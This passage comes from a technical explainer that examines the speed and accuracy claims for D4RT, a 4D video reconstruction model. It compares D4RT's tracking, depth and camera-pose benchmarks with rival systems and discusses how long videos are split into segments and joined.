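The table compares how many tracks each system produces in the same time, but most readers would probably take "300 times faster" to mean that the same job takes 1/300 of the time. The estimates allow that comparison too.

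| Tracks | Compared system | Its time per frame (ms) | D4RT's estimated time per frame (ms) | D4RT faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | SpatialTrackerV2 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 times |
| 84 | SpatialTrackerV2 | 41.7 | 5.1 | 8 times |
| 219 | SpatialTrackerV2 | 100 | 8.5 | 12 times |
| 2,290 | SpatialTrackerV2 | 1,000 | 60 | 17 times |
| 5 | DELTA | 41.7 | 3.1 | 13 times |
| 408 | DELTA | 100 | 13 | 8 times |
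| 5,770 | DELTA | 1,000 | 147 | 7 times |

D4RT would compute the five tracks on which the factor of 300 is based about 13 times faster than DELTA. Across the whole table, the estimated speed-up for the same job ranges from 4.5 to 17 times, which is still a large improvement.

### Trackers built for every pixel

DELTA's figures in the table are also surprisingly low for a system built to track densely. Ngo and colleagues report that it follows hundreds of thousands of points through 100 frames in under two minutes, or close to one frame per second. Zhang and colleagues list only 5,770 tracks for it at that rate. They presumably ran it on individually chosen points, where its main advantage doesn't apply. In its dense mode, DELTA tracks a coarse grid of points and uses a second network to fill in the rest, so the extra points take little computation.

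DELTA may well be faster for that job. Following 200,000 points through 100 frames would take D4RT 20 million queries, or about 8 minutes at the estimated rate. The comparison is loose because the two papers may have used different hardware. DELTA also needs depth maps from a separate network and covers only what is visible in the first frame.

*DELTAv2* (Ngo, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2025), a faster version of DELTA, cut the time for dense tracking to a fifth. It came out in August 2025, four months before the D4RT paper, whose table does not include it. The method builds on the observation that neighbouring pixels usually move alike. In a test with one pass of the tracker, following only one point in 16 and interpolating the others cut the running time from 2,275 to 585 milliseconds and lowered the accuracy score from 74.3 to 71.2. DELTAv2 therefore begins with a sparse grid, estimates the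 motion of the points in between from their neighbours, and tracks a denser set in each successive pass.

The ranking of the older trackers also changes with the set-up. In *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026), SpatialTrackerV2 runs at 4 frames per second and is slower than the DELTA family. In Zhang and colleagues' table, it beats DELTA at 60 and 24 frames per second and loses at 10 and 1. One likely reason is that the 2026 comparison uses depth maps computed in advance, which saves time for trackers that need them as input but not for SpatialTrackerV2, which estimates its own. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether DELTA's time includes making the depth maps.

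### Tracking every pixel of every frame

D4RT can start a track from any frame, so it can also follow things that were hidden when the video began. Zhang and colleagues avoid tracking the same point repeatedly by using an occupancy grid, which records whether a track has already passed through each pixel of each frame.

1. Encode the clip and mark every entry in the grid as unvisited.
2. Pick a batch of unvisited pixels, which can come from any frames.
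3. For each one, run 48 queries to get its position at every moment of the clip.
4. Mark as visited every pixel at which one of these tracks is visible.
5. Save the tracks, and repeat from step 2 until no unvisited pixels remain.

For example, a video might have three frames, each a single row of four pixels. The camera is still, and a ball rolls past a wall from left to right, covering pixel 1 in the first frame, pixel 2 in the second and pixel 3 in the third. Tracking each of the 12 pixels across all three frames would take 12 × 3 = 36 queries.

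The algorithm could begin with the four pixels of frame 1. The ball's track marks one pixel in each of the three frames. The piece of wall at pixel 4 is always visible, so its track also marks three pixels. The ball hides the pieces at pixels 2 and 3 once each, so their tracks mark two pixels each. That leaves pixel 1 in frames 2 and 3, where the ball has uncovered a new piece of wall. One more track covers both, for a total of five tracks and 15 queries. A system that tracks only from the first frame would miss that piece of wall.

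Step 4 counts only visible points because a track can have a position at a pixel that shows something else. When the ball is in front of pixel 2, the track of the wall behind it still has a position there. If the algorithm marked the pixel as visited, it might never start a track for the ball. The decoder's visibility output prevents this as long as it is correct. If it is wrong, part of the scene can be left without a track. This can also happen when a track drifts from a swan's neck onto the water, because the algorithm then marks water as visited that no track has followed.

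Tracking every pixel in a 48-frame clip at 256 × 256 pixels would require about 151 million queries. At 25 microseconds each, they would take a little over an hour.

Zhang and colleagues report that the occupancy grid makes the process 5 to 15 times faster, depending on how complex the motion is. With the grid, a two-second clip at 24 frames per second needs about 10 to 30 million queries, or roughly 210,000 to 630,000 tracks, which takes an estimated 4 to 13 minutes.

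The saving is at most 48-fold, which would require every track to stay visible throughout and mark 48 pixels that no other track had marked. Real videos fall well short of this, partly because objects hide one another and leave the frame. When the camera moves closer to a wall, a patch that filled one pixel spreads over several, and a single track marks only one of them. The algorithm also starts tracks in batches, so some of them can follow the same point.

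Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier systems are poorly suited to this task, partly because trackers such as SpatialTrackerV2 need a lot of computation per point. At SpatialTrackerV2's estimated 430 microseconds per point, the same tracks would take between one and four hours. D4RT therefore makes the task feasible, but is still far from doing it in real time.

Depth maps and point clouds don't need the algorithm, because they take one query per pixel. Querying every pixel in the clip would take about 79 seconds, or 1.6 seconds per frame. A single 1920 × 1080 depth map would take about 52 seconds.

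### Camera positions at 200 frames per second

Zhang and colleagues also report that D4RT estimates camera poses at more than 200 frames per second on an A100, 9 times as fast as VGGT and 100 times as fast as MegaSaM. This separate test measures how quickly each system processes frames when the only output is the camera's path.

A speed of 200 frames per second is plausible given the estimated processing times. It allows 5 milliseconds per frame, and encoding takes 3. The remaining 2 are enough for about 80 queries, or a grid of roughly 9 × 9 points. The paper calls its grid "coarse" but doesn't give its size. With the 16 × 16 grid in Bi and colleagues' implementation, the estimated speed would drop to about 106 frames per second.

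To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of the other networks that were unrelated to camera estimation. They don't give the number of frames or the image sizes, both of which affect the result. D4RT shrinks every frame to 256 × 256 pixels, which keeps its encoder fast. VGGT slows down as the number of images grows. The times in the VGGT paper, measured on the newer H100, work out at about 71 images per second with 10 images but only 23 with 200. A ratio of 9 implies that VGGT processed about 22 images per second on the A100. That is plausible for a fairly long sequence, but the ratio would probably have been smaller for a shorter one.

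MegaSaM processes about 2 frames per second. It estimates depth as part of finding the camera poses, so its time includes some work on depth, whereas D4RT's 200 frames per second include no depth maps. Computing a depth for every pixel as well would take D4RT an estimated 1.6 seconds per frame. The hundredfold advantage therefore applies to camera poses and is a poor guide to the speed of full reconstruction.

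Speed-ups from different papers can't be multiplied either. Xiao and colleagues report a 50-fold speed-up for SpatialTrackerV2, and D4RT has an 18-fold advantage over SpatialTrackerV2. Multiplying the two would suggest that D4RT is 900 times faster than the slowest methods, but Zhang and colleagues measured it as about 100 times faster than MegaSaM. The 18-fold figure is based on track counts, while the 100-fold figure is based on the speed of finding camera poses.

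### One minute of video in five seconds

Le Moing and Sajjadi report that D4RT processed a one-minute video in about five seconds on one TPU, while earlier methods "could take up to ten minutes", a 120-fold improvement. They present this as an example of the 18-to-300 range, but it measures the time to process a whole video instead of the number of tracks. They don't specify the earlier method, the TPU generation or, most importantly, the output that D4RT produced.

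At 24 frames per second, a one-minute video has 1,440 frames. On an A100, the estimated times are:

| Output | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Encoding only | 4.3 seconds |
| Encoding and camera poses, at 200 frames per second | 7.2 seconds |
| A 256 × 256 depth map for every frame | 39 minutes |
| A 1920 × 1080 depth map for every frame | 21 hours |

These times leave out the overlap between the pieces into which D4RT has to cut a long video, which adds some encoding.

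Five seconds is enough to encode the video and estimate camera poses on a TPU somewhat faster than an A100, but not to produce dense output. Producing all the small depth maps in that time would require a TPU nearly 500 times as fast as the A100. Even if D4RT had used only 48 frames from the whole minute, their depth maps would take about 79 seconds. D4RT could track a few thousand points through those 48 frames in five seconds, so the example could also refer to sparse tracking.

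MegaSaM is a likely candidate for the slow method in the example. At 2 frames per second, it would need 12 minutes to process the video, close to the example's ten minutes. If MegaSaM is the slow method, the 120-fold speedup is much the same result as the hundredfold speedup for camera poses.

The University of Oxford writes that D4RT can predict cameras, depth and matching points "in just a few seconds". For a 48-frame clip, an A100 would take one to three seconds to compute the camera poses and one or two thousand tracks, so the claim is realistic for those outputs. Predicting depth for every pixel would take much longer.

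### Throughput and delay

All these figures measure throughput, the amount of video a system can process per second. Robots and augmented-reality glasses also need a short delay between an event and the system's output about it, and high throughput doesn't guarantee that.

D4RT's encoder processes a whole clip at once, because its global attention layers let every frame draw on every other, so it can't start until the camera has recorded the last frame. In the throughput table, D4RT tracks 1,570 points at 24 frames per second. If the camera records at the same rate, a 48-frame clip takes 2 seconds to record and 2 more to process. D4RT can keep up with the camera indefinitely, but its results arrive 4 seconds late for the first frame of each clip and 2 seconds late for the last. In 2 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 3 metres.

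Tracking fewer points reduces processing time, but recording the video takes just as long. To get answers about the newest frame quickly, a system could repeatedly encode the latest 48 frames, dropping the oldest ones each time. But each encoding takes 0.14 seconds on an A100, even if only one frame is new, so the system could do this at most about 7 times per second. The encoder appears to process more than 300 frames per second only when each frame is encoded once.

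At 24 frames per second, such a system might encode after every fourth frame. That leaves about 23 milliseconds per round for queries, enough to find the current positions of roughly 900 points. Those positions would arrive about 0.17 seconds after their frame and be used until the next set arrived 0.17 seconds later. By then they would be about a third of a second old, and the pedestrian would have walked about half a metre.

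Zhang and colleagues don't report any measurements of delay. Le Moing and Sajjadi describe D4RT as fast enough for real-time applications. The throughput figures support this for camera poses and sparse tracks on a data-centre chip, as long as the application can wait for the clip.

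## How accurate it is on the standard tests

D4RT scores best on most of the accuracy tests that Zhang and colleagues ran and comes second on a few. Where it leads, its margin over the next-best system ranges from almost nothing to a factor of two.

The researchers first compare the reconstructions by eye. MegaSaM's reconstruction shows a swimming swan several times, and π3 fails to reconstruct a flower at all. SpatialTrackerV2 follows the moving objects but leaves holes behind the swan and behind a train, because it tracks points from only one frame. D4RT's reconstructions have no such copies or holes.

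These pictures mostly show differences in what the systems can output. MegaSaM and π3 don't produce tracks of moving points, so pooling their points from every frame causes ghosting. The missing flower is a separate failure, because a system without tracks can still place a flower correctly in each frame. Zhang and colleagues also chose the examples, so scores on large sets of videos with known answers are better evidence of accuracy.

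### The tracking test

*TAPVid-3D* (Koppula, Rocco and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,569 real video clips from three sources, with the true 3D paths worked out for selected points.

| Part | Footage | Clips | Frames per clip | Source of the true tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria Digital Twin (ADT) | First-person video from camera glasses in two home-like studios | 1,956 | 300 | Digital replicas of the rooms and objects |
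| DriveTrack | Street video from Waymo cars | 2,457 | 25 to 300 | Lidar and hand-marked boxes around vehicles |
| Panoptic Studio | People playing ball, swinging rackets and so on in a recording dome | 156 | 150 | A 3D reconstruction from many cameras |

Each part covers a narrow kind of motion. In a DriveTrack clip, the scored points are all on a single vehicle, which is rigid. ADT's digital replicas leave out the wearer's hands, so hands can block the view of scored points, but none of the scored points are on them. Panoptic Studio is the only part with bodies that bend, and all its clips were recorded in the same dome.

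The true tracks contain some errors too. For Panoptic Studio, Koppula and colleagues took them from an earlier reconstruction that fits small coloured blobs to the footage, and some blobs were misplaced on surfaces of uniform colour. They removed tracks that strayed off the person or whose visibility flickered, then checked a sample of the videos by hand.

The test uses three scores. **Occlusion accuracy** is the share of cases in which the tracker correctly predicts whether a point is visible. **APD** is the share of visible points that the tracker places close enough to their true positions, averaged over five thresholds. Each threshold starts as a distance in the image, $\delta_{\text{2D}}$, of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels. For a point at depth $Z$, the permitted error in space is

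$$\delta_{\text{3D}}=\frac{Z\,\delta_{\text{2D}}}{f}.$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a point 10 metres away, the thresholds are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 centimetres. A prediction 5 centimetres off falls within the last two, so it scores 0.4.

**AJ**, short for average Jaccard, combines position and visibility:

$$\text{AJ}=\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}},$$

again averaged over the thresholds. TP counts visible points that the tracker marks as visible and places within the threshold. FP counts points that it marks as visible but that are hidden or too far off. FN counts visible points that it marks as hidden or misplaces. Suppose a clip has 100 visible points, and a tracker marks them all as visible but places only 50 within the threshold. Its APD at that threshold is 0.5. The 50 misses count as both false positives and false negatives, so its AJ is 50/150, or 0.33.

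Since most trackers can't determine absolute size, the standard rule is to first multiply all of a tracker's predictions for a video by one number, the median ratio of true to predicted distance. The choice of rescaling rule has a large effect on the scores. When Koppula and colleagues combined COLMAP with a 2D tracker called BootsTAPIR, they got an AJ of 0.091 on ADT with the standard rule and 0.288 when they rescaled each track separately.

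Estimating depth is the hard part of this test. When Koppula and colleagues scored BootsTAPIR's tracks on DriveTrack, its AJ was 0.629 in 2D but only 0.054 in 3D, with depths from a separate network.

### Tracking results

Zhang and colleagues ran the test twice, once with only the video and once with the camera's true intrinsics as well. The table gives the AJ for each part. CoTracker3 is a 2D tracker, which the researchers paired with depth from either UniDepthV2 or VGGT.

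| Tracker | DriveTrack | ADT | Panoptic Studio | DriveTrack, known intrinsics | ADT, known intrinsics | Panoptic Studio, known intrinsics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3 + UniDepthV2 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.173 | 0.205 |
| CoTracker3 + VGGT | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.175 | 0.215 |
| DELTA | – | – | – | 0.170 | 0.199 | 0.175 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.064 | 0.260 | 0.097 | 0.195 | 0.303 | 0.175 |
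| D4RT | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.138 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.372 |

On DriveTrack without known camera intrinsics, D4RT scores 0.257, twice the next-best system's score. Much of this lead seems to come from estimating the focal length better. With the true intrinsics, D4RT's lead shrinks to 24% over CoTracker3 with VGGT.

On Panoptic Studio, known camera intrinsics increase D4RT's lead from 16% to 73%. The cameras there don't move, so there is no parallax to help estimate the focal length, which may be why D4RT does poorly when it isn't given that value. With the focal length known, D4RT is clearly the best at tracking people. This is impressive because none of its named training datasets combines real footage with 3D tracks on people.

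On ADT without known camera intrinsics, D4RT scores lower than SpatialTrackerV2 on AJ (0.240 against 0.260), APD (0.319 against 0.342) and occlusion accuracy (0.926 against 0.936). With known intrinsics, D4RT's AJ is 0.004 higher, which is practically a tie.

D4RT has the highest occlusion accuracy of the group on the other two parts, at 0.875 on DriveTrack and 0.897 on Panoptic Studio. The DriveTrack score is less impressive than it looks, since Koppula and colleagues got 0.808 there with a baseline that leaves every point where it started, presumably because the points are visible most of the time.

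Even D4RT's good scores leave a lot of room for improvement. Its APD on DriveTrack without known intrinsics is 0.345. That score is an average over five thresholds, and for it to be so low, more than half of D4RT's predictions must miss the two tightest thresholds.

In another version of the test, the tracker has to give every position in one fixed coordinate system, so it also has to account for the camera's movement. Zhang and colleagues left out Panoptic Studio, where the cameras are still. Without known intrinsics, D4RT's APD on DriveTrack was 0.373, against 0.205 for CoTracker3 with VGGT. On ADT it again trailed SpatialTrackerV2, by 0.319 to 0.336, which means it got slightly fewer points within the thresholds. But SpatialTrackerV2's misses were larger, and its average distance from the true position was 0.238, compared with 0.096 for D4RT (the paper gives no unit).

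### Overlap with the training data

D4RT's largest lead without known camera intrinsics is on footage that closely resembles its training data. The DriveTrack clips come from Waymo Open, which is also one of D4RT's training datasets. Waymo Open has separate training and testing portions, but neither Koppula and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues say which they used. An example command in the instructions for *DriveTrack*'s software uses the training portion, but that doesn't establish which videos went into TAPVid-3D.

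D4RT may therefore have trained on some of the videos in the test. Even if it didn't, it trained on video from the same kind of car, with the same cameras and similar streets, unlike a tracker trained only on simulated video.

But training on Waymo footage is not enough for a high score. In *TrackEverything*, Jain, Paruchuri and colleagues (2026) tested two other networks that were also trained on it, Any4D and V-DPM. On DriveTrack, Any4D had an APD of 0.071 and V-DPM 0.147, far below D4RT's 0.410 with known intrinsics. The overlap also can't explain D4RT's lead on Panoptic Studio. The size of the DriveTrack lead is less trustworthy because of the overlap, but the lead probably shouldn't be dismissed.

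Zhang and colleagues also used ScanNet both for training and for testing depth, point clouds and camera poses. They don't say whether they kept the training and test videos separate.

Three of D4RT's authors, Skanda Koppula, Ignacio Rocco and Andrew Zisserman, also created the TAPVid-3D benchmark, so they knew it better than most of their competitors did. But they had published its rules and metrics more than a year before the D4RT paper, and other groups have since adopted it. Other researchers created the remaining tests in the paper.

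### Newer trackers

In September 2026, Jain and colleagues compared their tracker, TrackEverything, with several others on 48-frame clips from TAPVid-3D. They couldn't run D4RT, which has no public code or weights, so they copied the scores that the D4RT paper reports for known camera intrinsics. The table gives each tracker's APD. Every tracker except D4RT used depth from VGGT-Ω, the 2026 successor to VGGT.

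| Tracker | ADT | DriveTrack | Panoptic Studio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0.249 | 0.327 |
| CoTracker3 | 0.431 | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.341 |
| TAPIP-3D | 0.456 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.341 |
| DELTAv2 | 0.443 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.344 |
| TrackEverything | 0.457 | 0.282 | 0.301 | 0.347 |
| D4RT | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.498 | 0.439 |

All five of the other trackers beat D4RT on ADT, but D4RT is far more accurate than any of them on the other two parts. Nine months after its release, D4RT still had the best average in this comparison by a wide margin.

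The improvement on ADT seems to come more from better depth than from better tracking. With depth from π3 instead of VGGT-Ω, TrackEverything's score falls to 0.393, below D4RT's. With depth from sensors, it rises to 0.465 on ADT and to 0.717 on Panoptic Studio. D4RT can't take depth from another source, so it can't benefit from a better depth network or a depth camera.

D4RT's copied scores rely on true intrinsics, which would give it an unfair advantage if the other trackers didn't have them. Jain and colleagues don't say whether they did, but the conditions were probably similar. When Jain and colleagues also ran SpatialTrackerV2 with its own depth, it scored 0.377, 0.286 and 0.251. These scores are much closer to what Zhang and colleagues found with known intrinsics (0.404, 0.275 and 0.270) than without them (0.342, 0.100 and 0.152).

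It is less certain that the two teams used the same clips. Jain and colleagues used the benchmark's small set, which has 50 clips per part, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which set they used.

All of D4RT's scores are for 48-frame clips, which last 1.6 seconds in ADT and 4.8 seconds in DriveTrack. Trackers usually do worse on longer clips. CoTracker3's APD on ADT drops from 0.431 to 0.345 when it follows points through the full 300 frames. D4RT's scores are therefore not comparable with scores for full-length clips, including those in the original TAPVid-3D paper.

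Some other 2026 results follow different rules. *Track4World* uses clips of 16 and 50 frames. The tracker in *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* was trained on the larger of TAPVid-3D's two sets and tested on the smaller one, although Koppula and colleagues write that they did not intend the benchmark for training.

### Point clouds

In this test, a system must place every pixel of a video in one coordinate system, so errors in depth and in camera position both count. Zhang and colleagues used Sintel, the animated film with a lot of motion, and ScanNet, which shows still rooms. They shifted each predicted point cloud to match the centre of the true one, then measured the average distance between predicted and true points, where lower is better.

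| System | Sintel | ScanNet |
|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | 1.718 | 0.064 |
| VGGT | 1.582 | 0.063 |
| MegaSaM | 1.531 | 0.072 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 1.375 | 0.036 |
| π3 | 1.139 | 0.030 |
| D4RT | 0.768 | 0.028 |

D4RT's error is a third lower than π3's on Sintel but only 7% lower on ScanNet. D4RT may have trained on some of the rooms in ScanNet.

The ghosting in the visual comparison doesn't seem to affect these scores. The test compares the position reconstructed for each pixel with the true position of its contents in that frame, so a system that produces a separate copy of a running figure for each frame can still get a perfect score if every copy is in the right place. D4RT's advantage on Sintel must therefore come from more accurate geometry, not from its ability to link the copies into tracks.

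### Depth

The depth test adds KITTI, filmed from a car, and Bonn, filmed indoors with people moving about. The score is **AbsRel**, the average error as a fraction of the true distance. An AbsRel of 0.02 means the estimated distance to a wall 3 metres away is typically off by 6 centimetres. The first table gives the error after matching only the overall scale of each video's estimates to the true distances.

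| System | Sintel | ScanNet | KITTI | Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSaM | 0.342 | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.056 |
| VGGT | 0.318 | 0.044 | 0.094 | 0.055 |
| MapAnything | 0.397 | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.209 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| π3 | 0.241 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| D4RT | 0.171 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.036 |

The second gives the error after also correcting for a constant shift.

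| System | Sintel | ScanNet | KITTI | Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSaM | 0.249 | 0.047 | 0.101 | 0.056 |
| VGGT | 0.247 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MapAnything | 0.306 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.978 |
| π3 | 0.163 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| D4RT | 0.148 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.036 |

Except on Sintel, D4RT and π3 are about equally accurate. They tie on KITTI when only the scale is matched, D4RT is ahead by 0.001 on ScanNet, and π3 is ahead by 0.003 on Bonn. Zhang and colleagues call D4RT's results "top-tier", which is fair. Someone who only needs depth maps of ordinary indoor scenes would gain little accuracy by switching from π3 to D4RT, and would have to wait for many more queries.

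D4RT does better on Sintel, with an error 18% below SpatialTrackerV2's and 29% below π3's when only the scale is matched. Sintel is also the hardest of the four tests, and even D4RT is off by 17% on average, or 1.7 metres for something 10 metres away.

In the second table, SpatialTrackerV2's error on Bonn is 0.042 with one correction and 0.978 with two. One of these numbers is almost certainly wrong, because an extra correction should make the fit better or leave it about the same. Either the alignment failed or someone copied the wrong figure. The mistake doesn't affect D4RT's ranking.

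### Camera positions

Zhang and colleagues tested camera pose estimation on Sintel, ScanNet and Re10K, a collection of video tours of homes. **ATE** is the error in the camera's position along its path, and the rotation error is in degrees.

**Pose AUC**, the score for Re10K, measures how accurately a system estimates the camera's rotation and direction of travel between pairs of frames. It is the percentage of pairs for which both errors are within a threshold, averaged over every threshold up to 30 degrees. A perfect system would score 100.

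| System | Sintel, ATE | Sintel, rotation | ScanNet, ATE | ScanNet, rotation | Re10K, pose AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | 0.202 | 2.383 | 0.023 | 0.438 | 68.7 |
| VGGT | 0.168 | 0.428 | 0.016 | 0.316 | 70.2 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.126 | 1.052 | 0.018 | 0.324 | 75.7 |
| π3 | 0.086 | 0.248 | 0.015 | 0.291 | 78.7 |
| MegaSaM | 0.074 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.839 | 71.0 |
| D4RT | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.014 | 0.302 | 83.5 |

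D4RT's clearest win is on Re10K, where it scores 83.5 to π3's 78.7. This is also better evidence of its accuracy than the ScanNet results, because Re10K is not among D4RT's named training datasets.

On ScanNet, D4RT is slightly better than π3 on position and slightly worse on rotation. The rotation difference is about a hundredth of a degree, which would move a point 10 metres away by 2 millimetres.

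On Sintel, D4RT's ATE is 12% lower than MegaSaM's, and the two models' rotation errors are equal. The lead in ATE is too small to mean much, because the test has only 14 sequences. In the comparison of encoder sizes, D4RT with its largest encoder had an ATE of 0.078, slightly worse than MegaSaM's 0.074, apparently after a shorter training run. Measurements also vary between groups. The π3 paper reports an ATE of 0.074 for π3 on Sintel, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.086.

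D4RT seems to match MegaSaM's accuracy on Sintel, which is still a strong result because MegaSaM takes about 100 times as long. MegaSaM does much worse than D4RT on the still scenes, with more than twice the error in both position and rotation on ScanNet.

### What alignment removes from the scores

For most of these scores, the researchers use the true answer to correct the predictions before measuring the errors. This makes sense for comparing systems, because a video alone doesn't determine a scene's size, and every system gets the same treatment. But someone using the model on a robot wouldn't have the true answer, so an AbsRel of 0.02 doesn't measure the error the robot would face.

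Suppose three objects are 2, 4 and 6 metres away and a system predicts 3, 5 and 7. Multiplying the predictions by 0.8, the best single scale factor, leaves an average error of about 9%. Correcting for a shift as well brings the error to zero, even though every raw prediction was a metre too far.

A user can fix the scale with one known length, but a single measurement isn't enough to find both a scale and a shift. The scores that correct only for scale are therefore closer to what a user could achieve. D4RT also compares better on these scores. On Sintel, it leads π3 by 29% when only the scale is corrected and by 9% when the shift is corrected too.

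The alignment also removes an advantage that some competitors have. MapAnything predicts sizes in metres, but these tests don't measure whether those sizes are right. D4RT would score badly in a test without alignment because it isn't trained to predict absolute size.

### Scores nobody else can check

All of D4RT's scores come from its developers. Other groups don't have the model's weights, so they can copy the scores, as Jain and colleagues did, but can't rerun the tests or try the model on new videos. Jain and colleagues left D4RT out of their ranking for this reason.

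OpenD4RT, the community reproduction, is much less accurate, so tests of it can't confirm the original's scores.

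## Long videos, hidden points and later changes to the query

D4RT processes 48 frames at a time, or two seconds of video at 24 frames per second. Software has to cut longer videos into segments and join the results. This works fairly well for the shape of a scene and the camera's path, but it can lose track of a moving point that is hidden where two segments meet. Several models from 2026 still query single points or frames but change the query to get around one of these limits.

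### Where the 48-frame limit comes from

The limit exists because the learned tables that turn a query's three times into vectors have no entry for a 49th frame. *UniQuery4R* explains that D4RT needs these vectors to specify which moment a query is about. The query draws on tokens from every frame at once, so the attention step alone doesn't determine the moment.

New vectors added to the tables would be meaningless until the model had trained on longer clips, and Zhang and colleagues trained D4RT only on 48-frame clips. Training on longer clips would take more computation because the encoder uses global attention.

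A user can make a clip cover more time by skipping frames. Taking every fourth frame of a 24-frame-per-second video makes one clip cover eight seconds. D4RT was trained on clips with varied frame spacing. But the software must interpolate positions in the skipped frames, which works poorly for a waving hand. Fitting a whole minute into one clip would leave one frame every 1.25 seconds.

### Joining segments

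In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe how they process longer videos:

1. Cut the video into segments that overlap, so that neighbouring segments share some frames.
2. Encode each segment separately. Each reconstruction then has its own coordinates and its own unknown scale.
3. For the shared frames, get the 3D positions of the same pixels from both segments.
4. Keep the 85% of these points with the highest confidence.
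5. Find the rotation, shift and change of scale (a Sim(3) transformation) that best fit one set of points to the other, using Umeyama's method.
6. Chain the transformations to bring every segment into the coordinates of the first.

The fit in step 5 can still work when objects move, because both segments contain the same frames. A passing car is in the same place at the same moment in both. Badly estimated points are a bigger problem, and step 4 removes some of them.

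The researchers tested the procedure on two sequences from KITTI, the dataset filmed from a car. The table gives the average error in the camera's position along its path, in metres.

| System | Sequence 00 | Second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 58.7 | 36 |
| π3 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| D4RT | 15.5 | 16.3 |

On sequence 00, D4RT's error is less than half of π3's and about a quarter of VGGT's. On the second sequence, D4RT and π3 are nearly tied. Two drives are too few to establish that D4RT drifts less than π3 in general. The appendix doesn't give the segment length or overlap for any of the three systems. Segment length matters because VGGT can process hundreds of images at once, and longer segments would have needed fewer joins.

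D4RT's output has no absolute scale, so the researchers must have fitted the estimated path to the true one before measuring errors in metres. That fit spreads the drift over the whole drive, so a car that relied on D4RT alone would probably be further off by the end than the measured errors indicate.

### Why errors accumulate

Write the transformation from segment $k+1$ to segment $k$ as

$$S_k(\mathbf{x})=s_k R_k\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{t}_k .$$

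A point in segment $K$ reaches the coordinates of the first segment through

$$S_1\circ S_2\circ\cdots\circ S_{K-1},$$

so an error in any one join affects every later segment, even if those segments are perfect in themselves. If one join is off by a single degree, everything 500 metres further down the road is off by almost 9 metres.

Scale errors multiply with each join between segments. With 48-frame segments that share 8 frames, a 1,000-frame video has 24 joins. If each join made the next segment 1% too large, the last segment would be 27% too large. If each 1% error were equally likely to enlarge or shrink the next segment, the errors would partly cancel, and the last segment would typically be off by about 5%.

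Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Align*, show both kinds of drift on KITTI with earlier systems that join segments this way. In one example, the estimated path shrinks into a distorted cluster, and in another it veers away from the true route. Their method ties each segment's scale to geometric properties of the scene that should stay constant, which reduced the position error by 30% on one sequence and 45% on another.

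Zhang and colleagues used only the first stage of the procedure in *VGGT-Long* (2025). The full method also looks for places that the camera visits twice. It reconstructs an extra segment around each such place and aligns the segments from both visits to this extra segment, which directly links two distant parts of the video. A global optimisation then adjusts all the joins to fit these links. Zhang and colleagues left these steps out to measure the precision of the reconstruction model itself, so a practical system could do better than 15.5 metres on a route that crosses itself.

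If the camera never returns to the same place, there are no repeat visits to link distant segments of the video. For such routes, *VGGT-Bridge* (2026) also runs VGGT on widely spaced frames to get a coarse reconstruction of a long stretch of video. Aligning two distant segments to that reconstruction links them directly, without relying on all the joins in between. The method needs no extra training. The same idea might work for D4RT, since its training clips had varied frame spacing.

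### A runner behind a column

D4RT can follow a point through a single clip even if the point disappears, as long as it is visible in the source frame. This requirement becomes a problem when tracking has to continue across the join between two clips.

*Point4D* illustrates this with a runner who disappears behind columns in a corridor. Suppose the video has 88 frames, split into two segments, frames 1–48 and frames 41–88. A spot on the runner's shirt is visible through frame 38, then hidden behind a column until it reappears in frame 51.

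In the first segment, a query that starts from a spot on the shirt in frame 10 gives a position for every frame up to 48, including estimates for frames where the column hides the spot. To continue the track, the second segment needs a pixel that shows the same spot, but none of the eight shared frames has one. If the software projects the estimated position into frame 48 and queries the pixel there, both that pixel and the colour patch show the column. The decoder will then probably follow the column, so the track will stop while the runner keeps moving.

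The software could instead start a new track when the shirt reappears in frame 51. That track may be accurate, but nothing links it to the earlier one. D4RT can also predict backwards, so the software could use the second segment to estimate where the shirt was in frames 41–48, then look for a track from the first segment that passes through the same positions. But it would be comparing two estimates of a hidden point, and neighbouring spots on a shirt are only centimetres apart. According to the Point4D paper, this kind of matching also requires a lot of computation.

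A longer overlap helps when the spot is hidden only briefly. The column hides it for 12 frames, so an overlap of 13 would always include at least one frame that shows it. But more overlap means more segments. With 24 shared frames, a 1,000-frame video has 40 joins instead of 24, which adds computation and chances for drift. No overlap can help if the runner stays hidden for 48 frames or more.

Bi and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues don't specify how tracks should continue from one segment to the next. The KITTI test measures only the camera's path. Bi and colleagues' implementation uses each track's predicted 2D position in the shared frames to continue it into the next segment, so the column problem can affect it. They found that OpenD4RT, the community reproduction, becomes less accurate as videos get longer.

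### Point4D: starting from a position in space

Point4D, released by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2026, replaces the pixel in the query with a 3D position. Its query is

$$(\mathbf{p},\,t_{\text{src}},\,t_{\text{tgt}},\,t_{\text{cam}},\,S),$$

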